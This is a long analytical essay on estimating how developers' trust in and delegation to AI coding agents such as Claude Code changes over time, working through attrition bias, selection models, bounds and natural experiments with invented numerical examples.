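The result for task order is the most relevant to usage logs. Delegation rose over the seven tasks even after controlling for trust, while trust showed no such trend. An odds ratio of 1.22 per task compounds to about 3.3 by the seventh task, which would raise a participant's chance of delegating fully from 10% to about 27%. Someone who saw only the choices might have concluded that trust was growing.

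Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory and say that learning, growing comfort or fatigue could explain it. In the first group of 31 participants, everyone saw the videos in the same order, so differences between the videos could also explain a change across tasks. After adjusting for these differences, the odds ratio was 1.24, with an interval from 1.00 to 1.53, so the evidence for any effect is weak.

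The link between trust and delegation within a person is much stronger, but it may not be causal. An easy video could make the AI's answer look convincing and also make delegation seem safe. Participants rated their trust just before choosing, which may have encouraged them to make choices consistent with their ratings. Nobody handed over a task, and the choices had no consequences. The study lasted about 15 minutes, and 31 of the 87 people who opened it did not complete the session. It can show that trust and delegation are distinct, but not how either develops over months with an agent.

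### Who holds the data

Companies that operate agents have the best records for following the same users over time, but the data they publish often splits up those users' histories. Anthropic's June 2026 study of Claude Code averaged only 1.7 sessions per person. Many people must have appeared only once, which leaves few users whose earlier and later sessions can be compared. Sampling 5,000 users and keeping all their sessions would be far more useful for this question than sampling hundreds of thousands of separate sessions.

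Some employers share similar logs from their own staff with analytics firms. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code logs from the firm's customers with their GitHub activity. A human was active for no more than 30% of the time in 83% of the longest turns (the top 0.1%), compared with 9% of ordinary turns. But the analysis compares turns instead of following users over time, and the data are proprietary.

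*Evolving with AI* (2026) followed the same devices running programming tools from the software company JetBrains month by month for two years. It compared devices that used the company's AI assistant with 400 that never did. The logs record editing and other activity in the tools, rather than approvals of an agent's actions. Because the study required records for the whole period, it excluded anyone who stopped using the software.

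GitHub data are public. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects for signs of agents, such as commits listing an agent as co-author, and estimated that 22% to 29% of the projects had adopted agents. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) tracked projects monthly before and after their first agent-written contribution. But a project may have many contributors, and GitHub records what they submitted, not whether anyone approved the agent's actions along the way.

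SWE-chat, a public collection of session transcripts assembled by Baumann and colleagues, comes closer to answering this question. It includes 589 users, 78% of whom contributed more than one session. Users average about 30 sessions each, enough to estimate changes within many of them. An obvious trend to test within users is the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, which rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Meanwhile, the collection grew from about 200 projects in its first release to more than 700, so newcomers could account for much of the rise.

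SWE-chat has gaps that affect such an analysis. If a user abandons all of an agent's work, the session never enters the collection, so the data underrepresent the failures most likely to reduce trust. About 16% of sessions come from the recording tool company's own project. The published analysis covers interruptions and corrections, not approval settings.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers had exported with another tool, SpecStory. The SpecStory sessions come from 1,441 projects and run from September 2024 to April 2026, a longer period than SWE-chat covers. An analyst would first have to work out which sessions belonged to the same developer.

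In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave some access to its data to groups at Stanford and Oxford and to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations. Claude read the conversations and answered the researchers' questions about them, and the researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. METR's study compared Claude Code sessions from before and after a model release but did not follow individual users.

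According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each study drew on its own random sample and time window, so combining studies is an ineffective way to identify users. The appendix mentions research that follows users over time only as something the company might support later. Privacy need not rule out such research, since Anthropic could fit the fixed-effects model on its own servers and publish only the estimated curve.

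## What would the users who left have done?

A fixed-effects model compares each user with their own past, so it can't show what someone would have done after their last session. This matters most when people leave because their trust has changed. Suppose a user runs an agent in full auto-approve for three weeks, until it deletes a folder she had not backed up and she stops using the agent. If she had stayed, she would probably have gone back to approving each action. Her log covers the three weeks when her trust was growing but not the drop in trust that followed.

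Household surveys have the same problem. *Raking for Estimation and Inference in Panel Models with Nonignorable Attrition* (Franguridi, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a family whose main earner loses their job. The family is more likely to move, and the survey may then lose track of it, so the measured average change in income looks better than the true one. Fixed effects don't remove this bias if leaving depends on income both before and after the change.

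In an invented example, 1,000 new users have full auto-approve on in 20% of their sessions, and 300 of them are still active a year later. Those 300 began at 30% and are now at 40%. Half of the 20-point rise in the raw average is therefore a composition effect, because the stayers were already at 30%. The 700 who left must have begun at 15.7%. If L is the rate they would have reached by now, the rate for all 1,000 users is

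0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × L = 12% + 0.7 × L.

Nobody observed L, the rate at which the leavers would now delegate if they had stayed. If L is below 11.4%, the full group would now delegate less than it did at the start, even though the stayers' rate rose by 10 points. The leavers' rate would only have to fall by a little over 4 points for this to happen. Predicting how a typical newcomer's habits will develop requires L, but measuring how the stayers changed does not.

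### Why people leave

Deng, Hillygus and colleagues (2013), in *Handling Attrition in Longitudinal Studies*, classify exits by what the chance of leaving depends on. Sometimes it depends on nothing relevant, as when a company closes an office and everyone there loses their license. The users who stay are then a fair sample of the original users, and the exits only make estimates less precise. The exits among the 1,000 users can't have been of this kind, because the stayers and leavers began at such different rates.

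Exit may also depend on things the log contains. Users who have just seen several errors may quit more often, but among users with the same recorded history, leaving is unrelated to what they would have done next. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the exits are not random in the ordinary sense. Researchers should be able to explain more exits with agent logs than with most surveys, because the logs record errors and rejected actions as they happen. For example, novices abandon troubled sessions more often than other users, so trouble in the log may help predict who quits.

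The remaining exits depend on something no one recorded. A user may find a bug weeks after the agent introduced it, or read about an accident at another company. Her trust falls, but her log looks the same as that of a user who stayed. Deng and colleagues stress that the panel alone can't show whether its recorded history is enough to explain who left.

### METR's missing developers

Selection undermined one major study of AI coding tools. In early 2025, METR found that using AI made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer to finish tasks. That August, it began a second experiment, in which developers listed the tasks they planned to do and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The following February, METR (2026) reported that the new results were unreliable, mainly because more developers were declining to take part to avoid working without AI.

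The developers who did take part were selective about their tasks too. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI. Random assignment couldn't prevent developers from holding back tasks, because they chose what to submit before METR assigned the tasks.

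The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had returned from the first study and by 4% for the 47 new ones, though neither estimate clearly differs from zero. METR thinks the real savings are probably larger, because the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers another reason to decline.

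People who no longer want to work with a company's agent drop out of its usage logs, whereas METR's experiment lost people who didn't want to work without AI. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but it expects that to make the selection problem worse.

### Who has actually left?

An analyst has to decide who has left before correcting for exits, but the log shows only that a user's sessions stopped. A developer who has been inactive for three weeks may be on vacation. Recent sign-ups who have not had time to reach session 750 also don't count as having left.

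Some of the users who disappear from the logs may be those who trust the agent most. The February curve and the June 2026 study of Claude Code both cover only interactive sessions, and Anthropic notes in the June study that the non-interactive use it left out is a substantial share of activity. A developer who moved all their work into scripts that run the agent unattended every night would appear in the interactive log to have quit. If 100 of the 700 leavers in the example did this, and we count them as delegating fully, they alone contribute 10 percentage points to the rate for all 1,000 users.

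A user who switches to a rival agent has left if the analyst is studying trust in Claude Code. If the analyst is studying trust in agents generally, that person is still a user, but part of their history is missing from the logs.

A user who switches to a second account, for example one from a new employer after changing jobs, appears in the logs as one user who left and another who just started. If these apparent beginners delegate freely, they make beginners look more trusting than they are, so trust appears to rise less with experience. Matching accounts by device or payment details would identify some of these users but reduce their privacy.

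### Using the leavers' own records

The simplest correction starts from the leavers' rate before they left. In the example, the stayers' rate rose by 10 points. If the leavers' rate had risen by the same amount, it would now be 25.7%, and the rate for everyone would be 30%. A fixed-effects model gives the same answer if everyone changes at the same pace. The answer is wrong if people left because of how their trust was changing.

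An analyst can look for signs that falling trust led users to leave by aligning the leavers' histories at their last session instead of their first. If their use of full auto-approve usually declined over the final 20 sessions, but similar users who stayed showed no such decline, falling trust probably caused some of the exits. Finding no decline is less informative, because a user who quits right after an accident has no later sessions in which to cut back.

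Verbeek and Nijman (1992) proposed more formal tests in *Testing for Selectivity Bias in Panel Data Models*. One test estimates the same model twice, first on everyone and then only on people with complete records. If selection isn't biasing the results, the two estimates should differ only by chance. Another test adds a variable such as the number of periods in which a person appears. If that variable predicts the outcome, selection is a likely reason. This test requires a random-effects model, which treats lasting differences between people as random draws. Subtracting each person's average instead would remove the added variable, because it never changes for a given person.

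These tests can miss serious bias. In a three-period simulation by Verbeek and Nijman, the fixed-effects estimate from complete records was 78% too small. By their figures, comparing it with the estimate from everyone would detect a problem only about a fifth of the time in a panel of 500 people, but more than nine times in ten in a panel of 5,000. An agent company should have enough users for the test.

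More users won't help if both estimates are wrong by the same amount. In the earlier table of three invented users, A, B and C had all risen by 5 points when A left after session 200. The comparison would show nothing unusual, whether A left because of the price or because the agent had just wiped a disk.

Weighting allows different kinds of user to change by different amounts. Each user who stayed also represents users with a similar recorded history who left, so we weight each one by 1 divided by the chance that a user with that history stays. The table splits the 1,000 users by their early habits, again with invented numbers.

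| Early habit | New users | Stayers | Weight per stayer | Rate at start | Stayers' rate now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 750 | 150 | 5 | 10% | 25% |
| Trusting | 250 | 150 | 1.67 | 50% | 55% |

The weighted rate is 0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 55% = 32.5%. It is higher than 30% because the cautious stayers changed more than the trusting ones, and most of the leavers were cautious. With real logs, an analyst would predict each user's chance of returning after each session from their history so far, then multiply those chances together.

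Deng and colleagues warn that very large weights make estimates unstable. In the earlier example of two fixed types, only 39 of 750 cautious users reached session 750, so each would represent about 19 people, and a few unusual users could change the result. Weighting also assumes that the 600 cautious users in the table who left would have behaved like the 150 who stayed. If those who left quit over accidents that don't appear in their logs, the weighted rate will be too high.

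### Modeling the decision to leave

The economist James Heckman developed a method in the 1970s for cases where unrecorded factors affect both the outcome and who remains in the data. Applied to agents, it has two equations:

delegation = effect of recorded factors + U

tendency to stay = effect of recorded factors + effect of an outside factor + V

A user stays if the second quantity is above zero. U and V stand for everything unrecorded. If trust raises both, users who stayed despite little recorded reason to probably have an unusually high U as well as a high V. The method estimates how strongly U and V are related and subtracts the resulting bias.

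The outside factor must affect whether people stay without otherwise affecting how much they delegate. An expiring payment card might qualify, since some users won't bother to enter a new one. Suppose that, as before, 30% of users whose cards remain valid are still active after a year, and their delegation averages 40%. Suppose also that 25% of users whose cards expired are still active, and their delegation averages 41%. Cards expire regardless of trust, so the two groups would have had the same average if everyone had stayed. The expired-card group lost more people and has the higher average, which suggests that the extra people it lost delegated less than those who stayed.

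Heckman's standard formula, which assumes that U and V follow a normal distribution, gives a rate of about 30% for everyone. A straight line through the same two points gives 26%. The data cover only the cases where 25% or 30% of users stay, so the analyst has to assume the shape of the curve from there to 100%.

Good outside factors are hard to find. In *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, the economist David Lee (2008) found no credible one for his study of a US job training program, because every recorded trait that predicted whether people had a job could also have affected their wages. For agents, a price rise may be unsuitable because it could also make people delegate less to save their allowance. Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default is unsuitable because it changed delegation directly.

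A joint model can work without an outside factor by treating trust as a hidden quantity that changes from session to session. One equation describes how successes and errors change trust, another links trust to delegation, and a third links trust to the risk of quitting. The analyst estimates all three together, so a user who delegates less after two errors and quits after a third provides evidence about each equation. The learning model described earlier could serve as the first equation.

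This approach fits the problem well, but Deng and colleagues point out that such models depend on strong assumptions that can't be tested with the panel data. The log contains no behavior after the third error, so the model's estimate of that user's later trust comes from the equations the analyst chose. Trying several plausible sets of equations would at least show how much the answer depends on that choice.

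### Can new users replace the ones who left?

Survey researchers can often collect the missing information by drawing new people at random from the original population and asking them the same questions they ask people still in the panel. *Combining Panel Data Sets with Attrition and Refreshment Samples* (Hirano, Imbens and colleagues, 1998) shows how much researchers can learn from such a refreshment sample about why people leave.

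Deng and colleagues explain the method using a yes-or-no question asked on two dates. There are four possible pairs of answers, and each person either stays or leaves, which makes eight combinations. Data from the stayers show how common four of these are. The number of leavers, their first answers and the refreshment sample's answers on the second date supply three more facts. In place of the one fact still missing, Hirano and colleagues assume that the first and second answers each affect the chance of staying separately, and that no particular pair has an extra effect.

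Deng and colleagues tested this with simulated panels of 10,000 people and refreshment samples of 5,000. The true coefficient linking the first answer to the second was 0.70. The refreshment method recovered it, while a method that used only recorded history gave 0.84. But the refreshment method assumes that particular pairs of answers don't affect who stays, and when they did, it gave 0.99. That assumption could easily fail for trust, for example if people who go from full auto-approve back to approving every action quit far more often than everyone else.

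Franguridi and colleagues start with a table of the stayers' first and second answers, then rescale its rows and columns in turn until the totals match those for the original panel and the refreshment sample. *Closed-form estimation and inference for panels with attrition and refreshment samples* (2024) offers simple estimators under a different assumption. It leaves panels with more than two periods to future research, and an agent user's history can have hundreds of periods.

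New sign-ups can't serve as a refreshment sample for experienced users who left. A refreshment sample works only if being in the panel doesn't change people's answers. In usage logs, being in the panel means using the agent, which may itself have changed people's behavior. This month's sign-ups show how beginners behave now, not how the users who left would have behaved after another year.

*Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) examines panels in which taking part changes the answers. Data from new participants can then bound the size of that change among the stayers. Suppose this month's newcomers have the same mix as the original 1,000 users (75% at a rate of 10% and the rest at 50%). The stayers are 30% of their cohort. If they were beginners today, they would average at least 10%, like the lowest 30% of newcomers, and at most 43%, like the highest 30%.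 Their actual rate is 40%, so experience could have raised it by as much as 30 points or lowered it by as much as 3. In Okubo's model, the cohort's earlier records don't narrow this range unless the analyst also assumes something about how selection at different times is related.

A company could instead pay a random sample of the users who left to come back for a few sessions. That would show how they treat the agent now, but not how they would have treated it after months of further use. Some would refuse, as some of METR's developers did, and those who refused might be the ones who trusted the agent least.

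### Bounds

If no single estimate is credible, an analyst can calculate the range that the data allow. The economists Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski do this by assigning the missing people the lowest possible values, then the highest. If none of the 700 users who left would ever have used full auto-approve, the rate for all 1,000 users would be 12%. If all of them would always have used it, the rate would be 82%. The range is 70 points wide because 70% of the users are missing. Deng and colleagues mention a US election survey that lost 36% of its panel in less than a year. The same method would give a range of 36 points for any yes-or-no question in that survey.

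The range narrows under two modest assumptions, that the leavers would not have fallen below their own starting rate of 15.7% and would not have risen above the stayers' 40%. The rate for everyone then lies between 23% and 40%, and average delegation would have risen by 3 to 20 points. However, the lower limit excludes users who would have lost trust after an accident, and the upper limit excludes those who would have moved everything into automated scripts. If 100 of the leavers had moved entirely to scripts and the other 600 had been at or below 40%, the rate for everyone could have been as high as 46%.

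Such assumptions can change the result substantially. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found an overall speedup of 6%. When TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and filled them in using estimates from the high end of those observed, the speedup rose to 20%. TFD presented this as a rough illustration that was deliberately on the high side.

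Random assignment can produce much tighter bounds. Lee wanted to know whether the Job Corps training program raised wages, but the data contain wages only for people with jobs. If training helps some people find work, the employed members of the training group include people who would not have had jobs without it, and the employed members of the comparison group include no such people. Lee calculates what share of the employed training group these extra people make up. He gets one bound by removing that share from the bottom of the training group's wages and comparing the rest with the comparison group's wages, and the other by removing it from the top instead.

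Ninety weeks after assignment, this method put the program's effect on wages between 4.2% and 4.3%, even though about 54% of people had no recorded wage. The range was narrow because nearly equal shares of the two groups had jobs. By comparison, Horowitz and Manski's method gave a range from −75% to +80% at four years.

An agent company could use this approach by giving a random half of its new users a larger usage allowance, so that they gain experience faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 of 1,000 users with the larger allowance are still active a year later, compared with 300 of 1,000 others. The larger allowance then kept 100 extra users, but we can't tell which of the 400 they are. If 100 of the 400 use full auto-approve in 10% of sessions, 200 in 40% and 100 in 80%, removing the 100 who use it most leaves an average of 30%, and removing the 100 who use it least leaves 53%.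 If the other group averages 40%, the larger allowance changed delegation by between −10 and +13 percentage points. This range applies only to people who would have stayed with either allowance.

These bounds hold only if the larger allowance doesn't cause anyone to quit who would otherwise have stayed. That is doubtful with agents, because heavier use gives people more chances to have an accident that makes them quit.

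## Was it experience, or a better model and a changed product?

Models and products change while users gain experience, so an analyst who follows the same users and corrects for those who left may still not know why the rest delegate more than they used to. In its February study, Anthropic gives one reason to think better models were not the whole cause.

### The longest turns grew smoothly

The median Claude Code turn lasts around 45 seconds, and that hardly changed over several months. But between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was steady, and Anthropic reasons that the length should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined it. The company suggests that growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and a better product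 may all have contributed.

Only one turn in 1,000 is longer than the 99.9th percentile, or about one in every 250 typical sessions, so a small group of users can move it. In an invented example, ordinary users never run a turn longer than 25 minutes, while ambitious users pass 25 minutes in 5% of their turns and 45 minutes in 2.5%. When ambitious users supply 2% of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. When they supply 4%, it is 45 minutes, although no user's behavior has changed and the median is almost the same. Their share could easily grow a little each week, and the 99.9th percentile would then also rise smoothly.

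A better model can also have a gradual effect if people switch to it gradually. Suppose 20% of the people still on the old model switch each week (again an invented figure). After four weeks 59% have switched, and after eight weeks 83%, when the next model may already be out. People who run very long turns probably switch sooner than most, which weakens this objection. But even they need time to find out what a new model can do, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which spreads any jump over a week.

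After mid-January the figure fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suspects that the doubling of the user base changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. In the invented example, if newcomers doubled the number of turns without adding any ambitious ones, the percentile would drop back to 25 minutes. The real decline was much smaller, but it came while the models were, if anything, improving, since Claude Opus 4.6 arrived in February.

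Part of the argument holds, since something other than capability affects the longest turns. But a smooth rise is not evidence that trust is one of the causes, because a changing user population or a steadily improving product would produce the same rise.

Anthropic also argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. If so, delegation could rise without a new model. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, that figure measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, so it can't be compared directly with a 42-minute turn.

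A better test would take a fixed group of users and check whether each user's approvals changed around the day they switched models.

### Comparing users whom an event reached with users it missed

In a natural experiment, an outside event changes conditions for some users for reasons unrelated to their trust. The unaffected users show roughly what would have happened without the event. Suppose a company gives a better model to customers on one plan at the start of May, and customers on another plan get it in June. The table gives invented figures for the share of sessions run in full auto-approve, for the same users in both months.

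| Plan | April | May | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model in May | 30% | 38% | +8 points |
| Old model until June | 26% | 30% | +4 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other, so the new model's estimated effect is 8 − 4 = 4 points. The first plan's users would have gained the other 4 points anyway, from experience and from whatever else changed in May.

The two plans can start at different levels, but the method requires parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had received the new model. This assumption would be false if customers on the first plan used the agent all day and were already loosening their approvals faster.

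An event study makes the same comparison week by week:

delegation = user's constant + calendar effect + β(k) + error

Here k is the number of weeks since the event, and the term β(k) applies only to users whom the event reached. The analyst sets β to zero for the last week before the event, so every other β measures how much the gap between the groups differs from the gap in that week. If the gap was already widening before the event, the groups were on different trends. A steady gap before the event is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out some other change in the same week as the event. The method also assumes that nobody reacted in advance, as people may when a company announces a change early.

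Some events affect all users on the same day, which leaves no comparison group. The analyst then has to assume that the earlier trend would have continued without the event, which is believable over a few days but much less so over a few months.

### Model releases

Analysts can use a model release to estimate how much a better model raises delegation among people with the same experience. They could take users around their tenth session and compare sessions from the week before the release with sessions from the week after. If the later users use automatic approval more, experience can't be the reason. The reason might be the model, its reputation, or the kind of customer a launch attracts. Comparing people who switch immediately with people who wait is less convincing, because those who switch immediately may be the people who trust the agent most.

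Companies also tend to change other things when they release a model. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt for its models to keep their messages short. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this instruction combined with other prompt changes to make the agent's code worse, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the instruction four days later. Any measurement of how users responded to Opus 4.7 in its first days would therefore include their response to the instruction.

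### What should happen when the agent gets worse and recovers

A temporary drop in reliability is more useful than a release for separating the effect of experience from that of a better agent. Experience and agent quality normally rise together, but during a drop, users keep gaining experience while the agent gets worse.

The invented learner described earlier has seen 100 good actions when an update makes the agent fail 20% of the time, and starts checking again about 70 actions later. If the fault lasts for 200 actions and the agent makes no errors after that, the learner will have seen about 33 failures by the time of the repair and will expect the agent to be right 89% of the time. It then takes about 390 good actions to bring that estimate back to 95%. With 40 actions in a typical session, this user cuts back on auto-approve after about two sessions of the fault but doesn't return to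 full auto-approve until about ten sessions after the repair. Someone who reads that the company has fixed the fault could sensibly disregard the failures and return much sooner.

A complacent user leaves full auto-approve on throughout. A very damaging failure might frighten them into checking for a while, but they would drift back to auto-approving even if the agent were still failing, whereas a learner would keep checking.

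If selection explains the curve, individual users keep their habits and the average moves only because some of them quit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 cautious users have full auto-approve on in 10% of sessions and 50 trusting users have it on in 50%. A fault in the agent then drives away 20 of the cautious users and five of the trusting ones. The average rises from 30% to 34%, so people seem to trust the agent more as it gets worse. The average could also fall, if the users who delegate the most suffer most from the fault and leave.

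| Explanation | While the agent is worse | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The same users delegate less, and those with short histories cut back first | They delegate more again, but slowly |
| Complacency | The same users hardly change | They hardly change |
| Selection | The same users don't change, but the average moves as people quit | The average stays where it is until people join or return |

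These predictions assume that users can see some of the failures. If they can't, a careful learner with no reason to check will also carry on as before.

### Three faults in spring 2026

Something like this happened with Claude Code between 4 March and 20 April 2026. Anthropic traced complaints about quality to three changes, one of which was the instruction to be brief. That instruction lasted only four days and arrived with a new model, so it is the least useful of the three for studying trust.

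The longest-lasting change began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April. Most users had kept the medium default. Those who had chosen their own setting could serve as a comparison group, but they probably knew the product better than most. The lower setting also made the agent faster, which gives people less reason to walk away and let it run. If users delegated less in March, either impatience with a less capable agent or shorter waits could explain it.

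A bug in Claude Code allows a cleaner comparison. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to discard the agent's older reasoning once after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Only sessions idle for more than an hour could trigger the bug. Few users would have had a reason to stay away for 65 minutes rather than 55, so sessions just above and just below the cutoff should otherwise be alike. An analyst could compare how closely users in the two groups supervised the agent afterwards.

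For that comparison, the analyst would have to know which sessions had the bug, because a separate change to the display suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic believes that the bug used up people's allowances faster than usual, and a user who hits a limit works less for reasons unrelated to trust. A simple comparison of the weeks before and after 26 March would also include any effect of auto mode, which had become available on Team plans two days earlier.

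In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded responses for some users but not others, according to the company's postmortem that September. Which server handles a request has little to do with how much the user trusts the agent, so exposure to the faults was closer to random. But the faults occurred before the users in the February study had signed up.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

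Anthropic released its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so everyone lost access until 1 July. The cause was unrelated to how users felt about the agent, as a natural experiment requires.

The event could show whether people who had loosened their approvals for Fable 5 tightened them again on an older model. These users could keep working because all of Anthropic's other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But three days was little time to form new habits, and people who tried the model that quickly were probably enthusiasts. Mythos 5 is even less useful here because only a few partner organisations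 had it.

Fable 5 also came back changed. A stricter safety classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude Code's weekly limits would stay 50% higher until 19 July, so people who normally ran out of allowance could gain experience faster in the same weeks that the model returned. A rise in delegation in July could come from the better model or from the extra sessions.

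Similar interruptions may happen again. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the government's new approach a de facto licensing system for AI models. An interruption would be a much better test if people had used the model for months before losing it.

### New permission modes

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default on Pro, Max and Team plans but remained optional for Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API. Comparing the two groups could show how much a default affects the way people work. Under the old default, a beginner who approved every action might have distrusted the agent or might never have looked for another setting. If new users who start in auto mode rarely switch to manual approval, then many beginners probably approved every action because they hadn't looked for another setting. But accepting auto mode takes less trust than accepting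 full auto-approve, because a classifier still screens the agent's actions.

The timing of any return to manual approval would also help distinguish three kinds of users. Users with fixed cautious preferences should switch back in their first sessions, while learners should switch back after they see the agent do something wrong. Complacent users shouldn't switch back at all.

The two groups are not ideal for difference-in-differences because administrators have more control over what Enterprise users can do. Anthropic also announced the change a week ahead and stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier that same day, so some people may have switched early. It planned to extend the default to the remaining customers within about a month, which would leave no comparison group.

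An analyst also has to decide what now counts as auto-approval. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permission checks. Suppose, in an invented example, that after the change 15% start in that mode, 60% in auto mode and 25% with manual approval. Delegation has fallen from 25% to 15% if only the bypass mode counts, but risen to 75% if auto mode counts too. Neither figure measures trust. Reporting each mode separately is safer, along with whether the user chose it, an administrator set it or it was the default. Even then, Claude Code returns to manual approval when the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so some approval prompts appear in the logs even though nobody chose manual approval.

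### Companies that introduce an agent in stages

Most of these events change the agent or the product. An employer that gives an agent to one department at a time instead changes how much experience people have. On a given day, staff in the first department may have used it for three months and staff in the last for a week, while everyone has the same model and product version. If the first department delegates more, the model and product version can't be the reason. The employees also didn't choose when to start, so this avoids the problem that experience, date and sign-up cohort normally change together.

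The order of the departments has to be unrelated to trust, and often it won't be, because managers like to begin with keen teams. An employer could solve this by randomizing the order, which would cost almost nothing.

Companies have also introduced auto mode at different times. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced a preview for Team customers on 24 March, with Enterprise and API customers to follow within days. The mode became generally available on 10 July. The healthcare company Garner Health made it the default for all 550 employees, which is useful because individual employees' trust didn't decide who got it. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiring permission prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing all checks. Delegation at Gusto was already rising, so a company without that problem would be a poor comparison.

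Staggered start dates can also bias the estimated effect. In an invented example, company A introduces an agent in March, and its rate of full auto-approve rises by 5 percentage points every month afterward. Company B introduces the agent in June and also gains 5 points in its first month. An analyst who uses A as the comparison group for B gets 5 − 5 = 0 and concludes that the agent had no effect. A regression that pools many companies can include the same faulty comparison without anyone noticing. Comparing B only with companies that haven't introduced the agent yet avoids this error.

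### What existing studies measured

Researchers have used these designs to study AI at work, but mostly to find out how much people produce.

*Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) is an early example of using outages to study this question. It examined customer-support workers who used software that suggested replies. During outages, workers who had been using the software still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. The gain was larger for those who had used it longer and for those who had followed its suggestions more closely. They seem to have learned from the software how to do the job, but the speed of their chats doesn't show whether they had also learned when to trust it.

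Researchers could also use an outage of a coding agent to test how a break affects supervision. A few hours away shouldn't change what a user has learned about the agent, but it might make a tired user more attentive. However, many developers would use a rival agent during the outage, and some would come back annoyed, which could also affect how closely they supervise.

The largest study of coding tools is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, for more than 100,000 developers. Developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so they compared each adopter with a developer from the same calendar week one year earlier who had been similarly active over the previous 12 weeks. They also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends, and ran the same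 analysis on coding tools without AI.

Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to about 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes. People may still be checking much of what agents write, but slow planning or a shortage of ideas worth releasing could also explain the gap.

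Their most relevant finding here is that the effects followed the timing of major model launches. Claude Code's longest turns, by contrast, grew smoothly. The measures are different, and a developer can produce far more code with a new model while supervising it exactly as before, but the finding makes it harder to argue from one smooth curve that new models matter little. The same approach would work well on approval logs. When a model launches, some users are in their second month with an agent and others are in their tenth. If both groups start delegating more in the same week, the launch is a better explanation than experience.

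In *More Than Productivity?*, Tang, Zhao and Karahanna (2026) followed 2,305 GitHub developers for 33 weeks around May 2025, when GitHub introduced an agent that takes on whole coding tasks. Developers who delegated to it did more exploratory work without doing less of their established work, and moved into roles with more say over what others did. "Delegation" here means only giving the agent a task. The study doesn't show how closely anyone checked the result, so developers in more senior roles may have reviewed the agent's code carefully or hardly looked at it.

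None of these three studies measured trust or recorded whether people let an agent act without approval. They do show that the designs work on this kind of data.

### Offering auto-approve to a random half of users

A company can run its own experiment instead of waiting for an accidental one. It can't reasonably force people to let an agent run unsupervised, but it can offer the setting to a random half of its new users and leave the other half to find it themselves. Statisticians call this randomized encouragement.

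Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of users who get the offer try full auto-approve in their first week, compared with 20% of the others. Three months later, the first group has it on in 32% of sessions and the second in 26%. The offer increased early use by 30 percentage points and later use by 6, so

effect of trying it early = 6 / 30 = 0.20,

or 20 percentage points. The division works because only some people respond to the offer. About 20% of users would have tried the setting anyway, and 50% wouldn't try it even when asked. Their behaviour is the same with or without the offer, so the whole 6-point difference must come from the remaining 30%.

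The estimate therefore applies only to those 30%, who are neither keen enough to find the setting alone nor wary enough to refuse it. The offer doesn't change whether anyone else tries the setting, so the experiment can't show how trying it affects them. This is an important limit because the selection explanation is about very trusting and very cautious users, whose choices the offer doesn't change. A more insistent offer would persuade some of the cautious users to try the setting, but the estimate would then apply to a different group.

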